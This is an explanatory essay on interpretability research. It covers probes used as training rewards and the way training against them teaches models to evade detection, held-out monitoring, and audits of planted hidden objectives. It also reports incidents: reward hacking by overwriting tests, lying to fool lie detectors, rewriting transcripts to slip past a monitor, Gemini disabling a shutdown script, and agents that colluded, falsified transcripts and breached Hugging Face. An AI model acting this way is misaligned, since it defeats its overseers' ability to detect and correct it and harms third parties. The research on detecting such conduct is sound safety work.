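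The incident replays suggest that the problem did not disappear at once. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but both often continued the attack in the replays, where an earlier model had already begun it. The two results are not directly comparable, because preparation alone was enough to count in the replays. Still, a developer who trained a model only on the decision to start an attack could miss this weakness. Training should also include long tasks in which the model discovers partway through that it is harming someone and has to stop and undo what it has done.

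## Internal signals as training rewards

Training Mythos 5 to stop partway through an attack would mean basing the reward on its behaviour. A developer who has found an internal sign of the problem could instead run a probe for that sign during RL and adjust the reward according to the probe's reading. This is the most direct way to use a diagnosis in training, but it reinforces any change that improves the reading, including changes that leave the behaviour the same. Preventative steering also uses an internal direction during training, but it doesn't reward the model for a particular reading.

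### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, tried using internal signals as training rewards to reduce hallucination. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims.

Gemma wrote long answers to questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the checkable claims, searched the web for evidence and labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that it is false.

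When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to reconsider it in a separate conversation. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response. Two more probes, again trained on Gemini's labels, score the retractions and the corrections. The reward is

$$R = L \times S \times p$$

where *L* measures whether the response is readable, *S* whether it is on topic, and *p* is the probe's estimate that it properly deals with the false claim. The original Gemma judges *L* and *S* by reading the text. Multiplying the scores prevents a high probe reading from making up for bad writing. With invented numbers, a clear response that scores 1, 1 and 0.8 earns 0.8, while a garbled one that scores 0.1, 1 and 0.95 earns only 0.095.

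The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes each response. The model being trained can therefore change its reward only by changing what it writes. Goodfire presents this as the safeguard that keeps training from teaching the model to evade the probes.

### How much came from the training

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims without help. Inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma was still writing it accounted for 35 points, because the rest of the answer then contained fewer false claims. The corrections themselves accounted for the other 13. The 58% figure also depends on generating 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to help choose one.

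The trained model reduced hallucinations by 31% when its corrections were kept out of the answer. The original Gemma, without RL, reduced them about as much when it was given the same monitoring and inserted corrections. A developer who wanted to repair the model's weights and then run it without probes should expect a reduction closer to 10% than 58%.

A model can also hallucinate less by making fewer claims, so Prasad and colleagues measured the average number of checkable claims per answer. It was 63.6 before training and 63.4 after. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, though the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

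To check whether training had made the reward probes less accurate, the researchers also ran them on the trained model's activations. The probes chose good responses about as often as they did with the frozen copy, so Gemma had apparently learned the intended behaviour and the probes still worked on it. This check used one training run of 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training could change the result. Gemini also graded both the training examples and the final answers, so a false claim that it tends to accept could count as a success in both, although the researchers audited its labels by hand.

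The probes used information that Gemma could not express in its output. When Gemma graded its own responses from 1 to 10, using those grades to choose the best of 256 responses worked nearly 15 percentage points less often than using the probes. The probes were also much cheaper, costing about $3,818 to compute rewards for the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search.

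An accurate probe does not always make a useful reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which also rewards a model using a probe on a frozen copy, found that a probe's accuracy and calibration were not enough to predict whether RL would succeed. A probe may classify test examples well but give nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes, so RL has almost no difference in reward to learn from.

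### How a reward can spoil a detector

Goodfire rewarded a good reading. A developer trying to stop misconduct would more likely subtract a bad one:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, p(h)$$

Here *p*(*h*) is the probe's reading of activation *h*, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose cheating earns a task reward of 3 and honest work averages 1. The probe reads 0.9 for cheating and 0.1 for honest work, and *λ* is 4. Cheating then earns 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, and honest work earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the penalty seems to work. But if the model ever cheats in a way that the probe reads as 0.1, it earns 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, and RL will reinforce that way of cheating.

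The developer would then have a model that still cheats and a probe that no longer detects it. In the audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, features for deception and concealment gave investigators evidence that was missing from the written reasoning. If Anthropic had trained those models to suppress these features, low activity in them would have been very weak evidence that the models were not being deceptive. Critics therefore want developers to keep interpretability tools out of training and save them for a final test.

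Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had raised the same problem in March 2025 for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. The monitors caught reward hacking well, but penalising what they caught could produce reasoning that concealed the hacking. When the reasoning is no longer reliable, a developer can still examine the model's activations, but it is less clear what to examine once training has made those misleading too.

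*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with two of the critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, about the straightforward version of this training for language models, but it defends research into other versions, using the human brain as an example. People seem to find it rewarding just to believe that a distant friend is happy, so a reward can depend on an internal belief. The example makes the idea plausible but does not provide a way to keep a language model's beliefs readable.

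Another, more general reply is that every training reward is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and developers already train on outputs despite knowing that models exploit the difference. Experiments can test whether activations are more fragile than outputs as training signals.

### Lie detectors that made models honest, or only harder to catch

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this by training Llama models on about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. They counted an answer as deceptive if it contradicted information in the prompt. For example, an app's assistant might tell an executive that nothing unusual had happened when the log in its prompt recorded an incident.

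The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They imitated human raters who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it, so an undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average value of lying is

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

The average value of a lie falls below 1, the value of telling the truth, once the detector catches more than a third of lies. If the detector catches half, the average is 0.5. But this calculation holds only if the model cannot predict which lies will be caught. If the model learns to tell only lies the detector misses, each lie is worth 2 again, however good the detector was at the start.

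GRPO is an RL method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the better ones. Some models trained this way lied in more than 85% of their answers while evading the detector, but the same method produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, which gives it much less opportunity to try new answers and discover which lies evade the detector. This method kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

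The other protection was a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$J = R - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

The term *D* is zero when the trained model *π* gives the same probabilities as the starting model *π*₀, and it grows as they diverge. A high enough *β* made the models honest even with GRPO. This relies on the starting model being honest, and the Llama models had already received honesty training. A developer repairing a model that already deceives people would need a more honest starting model.

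Cundy and Gleave could raise the share of lies their detector caught from about 35% to 99.8% only by allowing false alarms on as many as 25% of truthful answers. In practice, each alarm would send an answer to an expensive human expert, so developers would be tempted to choose a less sensitive setting, where the model is more likely to evade detection.

### Penalising reward hacking

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied cheating that appeared without prompting. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests that checked its code. They ran each version of the training ten times.

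Their probe followed the design Google DeepMind developed for Gemini. They trained it on related examples from outside the programming task and set its threshold to give false alarms on 5% of harmless validation examples. When they penalised the model each time the probe fired, most runs still ended in cheating, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original. Using a much larger language model to judge the text also failed in most runs.

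The researchers then simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random. Simulated monitors that were only 70% or 90% accurate worked as well as or better than real ones with the same or higher accuracy. The reward values explain why. Passing the tests earned 3 and code that ran earned 0.5, while the penalty was 3. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

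$$\text{cheating: } 3 + 0.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Honest attempts therefore earn more reward on average than cheating, as long as the monitor's mistakes are random. But a real probe repeats the same kinds of mistakes, so RL can find them. A cheat that the probe always misses gets the full reward of 3.5. Accuracy measured before training is of little use in predicting whether RL will find such a cheat, because the test examples come from a model that has not yet been trained against the probe.

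The models evaded the probe in two stages. At first they cheated in ways that it had never detected well. Later, once cheating was common, their activations also changed so that the probe gave lower readings for the same text. Wong and colleagues measured the second effect as

$$\text{drift} = p(h_{\text{trained}}) - p(h_{\text{original}})$$

If a cheating answer scores 0.8 in the original model and 0.5 in the trained one, the drift is −0.3. This outcome worries auditors most because other tools that read the same activations might also fail. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that training against probes could lead to either honesty or obfuscation. Their work suggested that an ordinary penalty would not cause such drift, but it did in these experiments.

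A probe trained on examples of the actual cheating did better. The researchers took the examples from three unmonitored runs, then used the probe in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. They also tried discarding attempts the original probe flagged, so that the model learned nothing from them. The table compares the results.

| How the probe was used | Did it prevent cheating? | Did the activations drift? |
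|---|---|---|
| Penalty, probe trained on other material | In few runs | Yes |
| Penalty, probe trained on this cheating, same runs repeated | Yes | No |
| Penalty, probe trained on this cheating, new runs | Largely | Yes |
| Flagged attempts discarded | Not reliably | No |

The new runs are the most misleading case because the cheating largely stopped while the probe became less reliable. The average drift was −0.32, at least as large as the −0.24 with the original probe. A developer who saw the improved behaviour might conclude that the repair had succeeded, but the probe could miss the cheating if it returned.

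Making the penalty stronger did not resolve the conflict. Runs in which the monitor had more influence on the reward had less cheating but somewhat more drift. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easy set ended in cheating, compared with all unmonitored runs on the hard set, probably because the model earned more reward for honest solutions to the easier problems.

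### Using a probe without rewarding its reading

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In the first, the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Penalising attempts that the probe flagged did not reduce this sycophancy. They then used a more sensitive threshold and easier questions, and discarded flagged attempts instead of penalising them. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and the share of correct answers fell by 1.2 points.

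In the second task, the model wrote biographies and received a higher reward for including more facts, which led it to invent some. The improved probe method reduced hallucination by only about 9 points, whereas an improved text-based judge eliminated the increase in hallucination. The probe had caught 68% of hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during RL.

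Goodfire's probes also targeted hallucination and did much better. They were trained on Gemma's own answers, and no other part of the reward favoured false claims. In the biography task, each invented fact added to the score, so the model earned more reward by evading the probe. A developer who finds that a reward is causing a failure should fix that reward before adding a probe to counteract it.

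The difference also matters for the frozen copy, Goodfire's main safeguard. A frozen copy stops the model from improving its reward by altering its activations, but the model can still learn to write text that the probe misreads. Cundy and Gleave's detector was also fixed before training, and some of their models still learned to lie undetected. Updating the probe during training would correct some of its mistakes, but many updates could favour a model whose activations no such probe can read.

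Another proposal is to train against one probe and keep others for auditing. This works if the model's evasion is specific to the first probe. Wong and colleagues studied judges that read text, rather than probes, and found that training a model against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy on the model's answers by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training also fell by 30% to 34%. The judges apparently shared weaknesses, and different probes trained on similar examples might too. A held-out tool should therefore use a different method as well as different weights. Developers would also need to test it on known cases after training, because a low reading could mean either good behaviour or a broken tool.

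Discarding flagged examples puts less pressure on the activations because the model has no penalty to avoid, but it is still a form of selection. If the probe misses one kind of cheating, those examples stay in the data and are still rewarded, as happened in the programming task. Developers can reduce this risk by using the probe to find a faulty task and then correcting the task, so that the repair does not depend on the probe catching every example.

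### Anthropic's rule against training on its monitors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), published with Mythos Preview, adopts a version of the held-out approach. It uses "Goodharting" to mean training that improves a model's results on an alignment test without improving its behaviour elsewhere. The term comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

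Anthropic says it does not train against monitors that read activations or chains of thought, with two exceptions. Some fine-tuning data came from earlier models' transcripts, and the filters for that data had access to the models' reasoning. A technical error also gave the code that computes rewards access to chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. These episodes involved computer use, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it may have made Mythos Preview better at reasoning without revealing its thoughts.

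Both exceptions concern written reasoning, so they are not evidence that Anthropic has rewarded or penalised activations. But they show that a policy of keeping a monitor out of training can fail by accident, so an auditor who relies on such a policy needs to check which data the reward code could access.

Anthropic also tested how well its RL monitoring holds up against attempts to evade it. The monitor flagged about 90% of the reward hacks in the test often enough for them to count as a severe problem. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks to look less suspicious. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe problem. When the model had up to ten rounds of rewriting and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below it. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train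 against the monitor, but the result supports its reason for not doing so.

The rule still allows monitors to influence training indirectly. When a monitor detects a problem, Anthropic builds a simple, fixed test that reproduces it and uses that test to compare possible repairs. The training data for the repair come from a third set of situations. Anthropic holds back the original monitors and audits until the end. This resembles the usual machine learning practice of dividing data into training, validation and test sets.

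For example, Anthropic traced earlier models' refusals of legitimate AI safety research to an imbalance between datasets, which had taught the models to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It confirmed that changing those features changed the refusal rate, then corrected the imbalance. The correction added no examples of safety research, so any improvement on safety research could not come from memorising the test. Anthropic has not tried to fix some other problems, including models reporting suspected wrongdoing to outsiders, because it has not studied their causes closely enough to correct them this way.

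It dealt similarly with the reckless actions that staff had seen from Mythos Preview, adding RL tasks that penalised them. It designed these tasks to differ from its evaluations and did not adjust them to improve evaluation scores. The tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, since that could have encouraged the model to misbehave more covertly. In the invented cheating example above, the model would have much less to gain by hiding its cheating if cheating earned no task reward.

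This separation has limits, because a company that keeps changing its training until an internal monitor stops flagging problems is still selecting for models that don't trigger the monitor, even if no single reward includes the monitor's reading. Anthropic acknowledges that frequently iterating against evaluations can have this effect, and says it changes training only after carefully analyzing the cause of a problem. To judge how well the final test had been protected from this selection, outsiders would need records of how many repairs the company tried and which tests it consulted between them.

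### Goodfire inside OpenAI

Goodfire's methods may soon influence the training of leading models more directly. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. The others are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all evaluation groups.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a plan for Goodfire to place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, where they will analyse model internals, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

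The partnership followed the summer's security breaches. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused the breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable without one. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

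The description that Mowshowitz quotes does not say that OpenAI will use Goodfire's probes as rewards. "Debugging" a training run could mean finding and fixing a broken task, which would leave the probes usable for later audits, or it could mean penalising an internal signal each time it appears. OpenAI would need to say which tools it will keep out of training before outsiders could rely on them as an independent check.

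To tell whether a probe isn't firing because the model behaves better or because the probe no longer works, an outside evaluator would need to see the training rewards and model checkpoints. Altman had promised such evaluators "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors will receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

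## Whether internal tools beat ordinary testing

OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire will be worthwhile if examining a model's internals uncovers faults that OpenAI would otherwise miss or find much later. Most cases so far can't show whether it does, because investigators used internal and black-box methods together and nobody knew the right answer in advance. A fairer comparison needs a model with a known fault and investigators with different tools.

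### A planted objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of this kind. Researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, then asked colleagues who didn't know about it to investigate. The objective concerned reward models, which developers train to imitate human judgement and use to score a chatbot's answers during RL. The researchers invented 52 scoring errors, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They taught Haiku that reward models make these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them.

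Haiku then exploited the other five as well. The only thing connecting those five to the rest was Haiku's belief that reward models scored them all highly, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it thought would score well. Further training taught it never to admit this.

Four teams investigated, with different levels of access to the model and its training data. After exploring freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three teams succeeded, and each made its breakthrough by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

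The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder. The team prompted the model with the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until it found one for reward-model errors, which took one researcher 90 minutes. Anthropic found the crucial documents just as well by using the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. This worked without the model's internals because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

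The SAE did have an advantage when the investigation started from a strange answer. If the model adds chocolate to an omelette, searching the training data for that recipe only finds more recipes. But some features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they caused it to add the chocolate. Investigators of real failures often start from an odd answer, so this is better evidence for SAEs than the 90-minute win.

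Simple prompting also revealed a lot. When auditors began the model's reply with text that looked like private notes, it sometimes went on to write a reminder not to mention reward models. It also revealed more when writing the user's side of the conversation, because it had been trained to conceal information only when writing the assistant's side.

The teams differed in their access to both the model and the data, so their results do not isolate the effect of either. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and said at the time that the work did not show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

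### Finding the objective without the training data

In a real audit, the data that caused a fault may be very rare, or no specific data may be responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game to see whether NLAs, which translate activations into text, could reveal the objective from the model alone. This time the auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no information about the original game. The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents.

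Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs found the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Auditors without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to show one of its quirks, ran the NLA on the answer, and found descriptions that connected the quirk to "known reward model biases".

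This is a clear improvement, but auditors with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time. A developer could run more audits. If each one independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The chance that at least one of ten independent audits succeeds is about 72% when each audit's chance of success, *p*, is 12%, compared with 26% when *p* is 3%. But the developer would have to recognise the correct report among several wrong ones, and audits that use the same tools will tend to fail for the same reasons.

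The value of an NLA also depended on which training data the auditor could search. When auditors could search all of it, NLAs still raised their success rate. When they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search worked well by itself and NLAs added nothing. Auditors with only the pretraining data did better than auditors with all the data, who tended to assume that misalignment comes from later training and searched mainly there. A developer who knows roughly where to look may therefore gain little from an NLA.

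SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model errors. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that AI auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them. An SAE can miss a concept that is rare in its training text, and in a real audit nobody knows which documents to include.

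The test favoured the NLA in some ways. The researchers built it from a copy of the altered Haiku, as they would when auditing a real model, so its weights already held what Haiku had learned about reward models. The NLA could have drawn partly on that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it.

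To succeed, an auditor had to show the model had learned that its quirks exploited documented errors in reward models. This gave the NLA an existing phrase to find, but a real fault may not have one. The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular quirks but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown fault would not know which layer to use.

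Internal tools helped more in the audits of 58 fine-tuned models described earlier, nearly doubling the auditor's success rate. In those audits, the tools could compare each model with its version from before fine-tuning, which greatly narrows the search.

### Detecting a problem that developers can already name

SAEs have been disappointing for detecting harmful requests, a task where the developer knows what concept to search for, unlike an auditor looking for a hidden objective. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and reported negative results in March 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because people could interpret what it relied on. This turned out to be mostly wrong, and SAEs also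 did poorly on tasks such as unlearning.

One possible reason is that an SAE leaves out part of every activation. If *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of activation *x* and *e* is the part it leaves out, the reading of an ordinary probe with direction *w* splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

A classifier that uses SAE features has only the first part, *x̂*, to work with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut-off is 3 and a familiar harmful request scores 5, with 4 from *x̂* and 1 from *e*. Both classifiers detect it. A new kind of jailbreak might also score 5, but with 2 from *x̂* and 3 from *e*. The ordinary probe still detects it, but the SAE classifier misses it because 2 is below the cut-off.

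The DeepMind team then made SAEs a lower priority because it thought they weren't useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. It still recommends them for discovering things nobody has thought to look for, but it recommends building a dataset of examples when researchers already know what they want to study.

Later results mostly support this division. The probes that Anthropic and DeepMind developed for their production models use labelled examples, not SAE features. But OpenAI's toxic persona feature came from an SAE, before anyone knew that a persona was behind emergent misalignment. Once researchers identified the trait, they could also find a direction for it by contrasting prompts.

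### A test that the model recognised

Black-box tests can fail because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by a developer of interpretability probes, cites figures from Anthropic's system card. The model never took the misaligned action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it mentioned suspecting a test in more than 80.

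Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from suspecting that a scenario wasn't real. Some of the steering directions came from contrasting pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Misaligned actions returned in up to 8% or 9% of cases with some directions, but in 0% to 5% with most settings. Steering along random directions had no such effect.

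The transcripts alone showed that the 0% was suspect, because Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote that it might be in a test. Steering added an estimate of how the model might behave without that suspicion. More realistic scenarios could provide a similar estimate without internal tools, but they are hard to write, and steering let the researchers keep the same tests. Anthropic's interpretation of the result is fairly innocent, that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even at its worst, the steered model behaved no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%.

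Nanda and colleagues consider this case a good example of useful interpretability because it repaired a test that had stopped working. It also supports their doubts about complicated methods, since SAEs did no better here than simple steering, though researchers had hoped SAEs would provide cleaner directions for concepts.

### Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown

The DeepMind team's example of solving a problem without internal tools is a July 2025 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model worked through a series of maths problems using a command line. It was told that if it requested the next problem, it would be shut down before finishing them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, which was in its environment, and sometimes did. Models sometimes resisted shutdown even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down".

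Gemini's failure to allow shutdown during a maths task could have been a sign of self-preservation. Because applying internal methods to such a large model would have taken considerable resources, the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused by two conflicting instructions, and sometimes gave priority to the maths. The researchers then added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence over the task. Gemini complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

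Editing the prompt is not conclusive by itself, because a model with a mild preference for continuing its work might also obey an explicit order. Mythos 5 usually stopped attacking the software maintainer when researchers ordered it to, although correcting its factual beliefs had made no difference. Confusion is a better explanation for Gemini because its reasoning described the conflict before anyone changed the prompt. That diagnosis depends on the written reasoning being honest, which is harder to assume for newer models that can reason more without writing it down. An internal check would be most useful when the written reasoning and the results of editing the prompt support different explanations.

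### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had plenty of the agents' written reasoning but, as far as their report shows, no evidence from inside the models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and some began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they discovered that they could exchange messages through a shared store of software packages.

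METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the correct flags, but they mistakenly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

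This belief also led them to look for ways to falsify the transcripts. Some managed to run one command while making it appear that they had run another. The investigators found such falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An investigator who relies only on recorded actions could therefore be misled.

The written reasoning was more informative, because the agents showed no interest in altering it and wrote openly about cheating. According to the investigators, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. This account comes from about 1,300 transcripts. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often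 unreliable.

The investigators could not run the main model, an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Henry quotes METR as saying that, according to OpenAI, its own researchers couldn't run it either. He also searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Neither report seems to draw on the model's internals, though the search does not rule out unpublished work at OpenAI.

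Without access to the model, investigators could not use some important black-box methods either. Resampling, which gave some of the best evidence about Mythos 5, could have tested whether agents still joined when they did not see their peers' messages, or when their own task was possible. The explanation that the agents wanted to help one another is plausible, but nobody could test it this way on the main model.

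METR has since called for much deeper access in future investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this would include running all the models concerned, reproducing the behaviour in similar situations, interviewing staff, and using classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests retraining models without parts of their data to see whether the behaviour changes. None of these steps requires reading activations, so even a much more thorough inquiry might not use internal tools.

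Even with access, investigators would have faced a problem of scale. At 500 tokens per activation, an NLA would generate about 5 million tokens for a 10,000-token transcript, so investigators could have applied it only to selected parts. Probes need little enough compute to run on everything, but investigators would have to decide in advance what to look for. Reading one agent's activations also would not explain how hundreds of agents coordinated. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the inquiry, concluded that nobody has good ways to understand or oversee such groups, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026).

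A simpler safeguard might have stopped the attack. OpenAI's current system for monitoring chains of thought was not running at the time, but Henry quotes the company as saying that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Why two leading teams changed priorities

By December 2025, the DeepMind team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda and colleagues explain that the team now chooses problems by their importance to safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which researchers can attempt on today's models and whose results they can check, such as finding the objective planted in Haiku. The team's SAE research had aimed to reconstruct activations more accurately, but after months of improvement the researchers still did not know what a better score would let them do.

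They also recommend "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought first, and developing something more complex only if these fail. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the method that solves a problem uses the model's internals. The team aims to have a good indication within two weeks of whether an approach is working.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later, but Lindsey gives a different reason for it. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it expects black-box methods to become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs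 monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Lindsey also points to the recent investigations of Claude's misconduct, which often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Those investigations are better evidence that internal tools are needed than that they work, because the internal evidence about Mythos 5 was weak and investigators learned more from questions and edited transcripts. Anthropic's case therefore rests largely on the prediction that models will continue to put less of their reasoning into words. The methods that explained Gemini's behaviour would then explain less, and developers would need internal methods to be ready by that time.

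### The case for seeking full explanations

Some researchers think both teams are giving up too much. In a comment on the DeepMind post, one critic argued that people rarely foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin, the critic said, could not have planned their work around its eventual effects, and might have done worse if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do, because they enjoy that kind of work most.

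*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the field's current practice of judging internal methods by direct comparison with black-box methods. Internal methods require more resources, so researchers who keep only those that win may discard work that improves understanding but has no immediate use. The post argues that NLAs fail on both performance and understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the description may be invented. The criticism of performance is too harsh, since NLAs did improve audits when there was no training data to search. But the criticism about understanding is fair, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the same limits. They add that a model may hold some information in a form it cannot put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger even though mechanistic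 methods could detect it.

Partial tools are also poor at showing that a model has no hidden fault. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5} \approx 0.46$$

The audit lowered the developer's estimate only from 50% to 46%. A full account of the model's computation could be much more informative, because it would not depend on the auditor happening to look in the right place.

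Nanda and colleagues think such an account is still far out of reach but do not rule it out. Goodfire is more optimistic. Its recent essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as Henry describes it, claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire bases this claim on preliminary audits and has not begun a full audit at that scale.

Even if the claim is right, understanding most neurons may not be enough. In some of the models from which dangerous knowledge had supposedly been removed, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought suppressed answers back. An audit that explained 99.9% of those neurons would leave about 460 unexplained, and a mechanism of that size could be among them.
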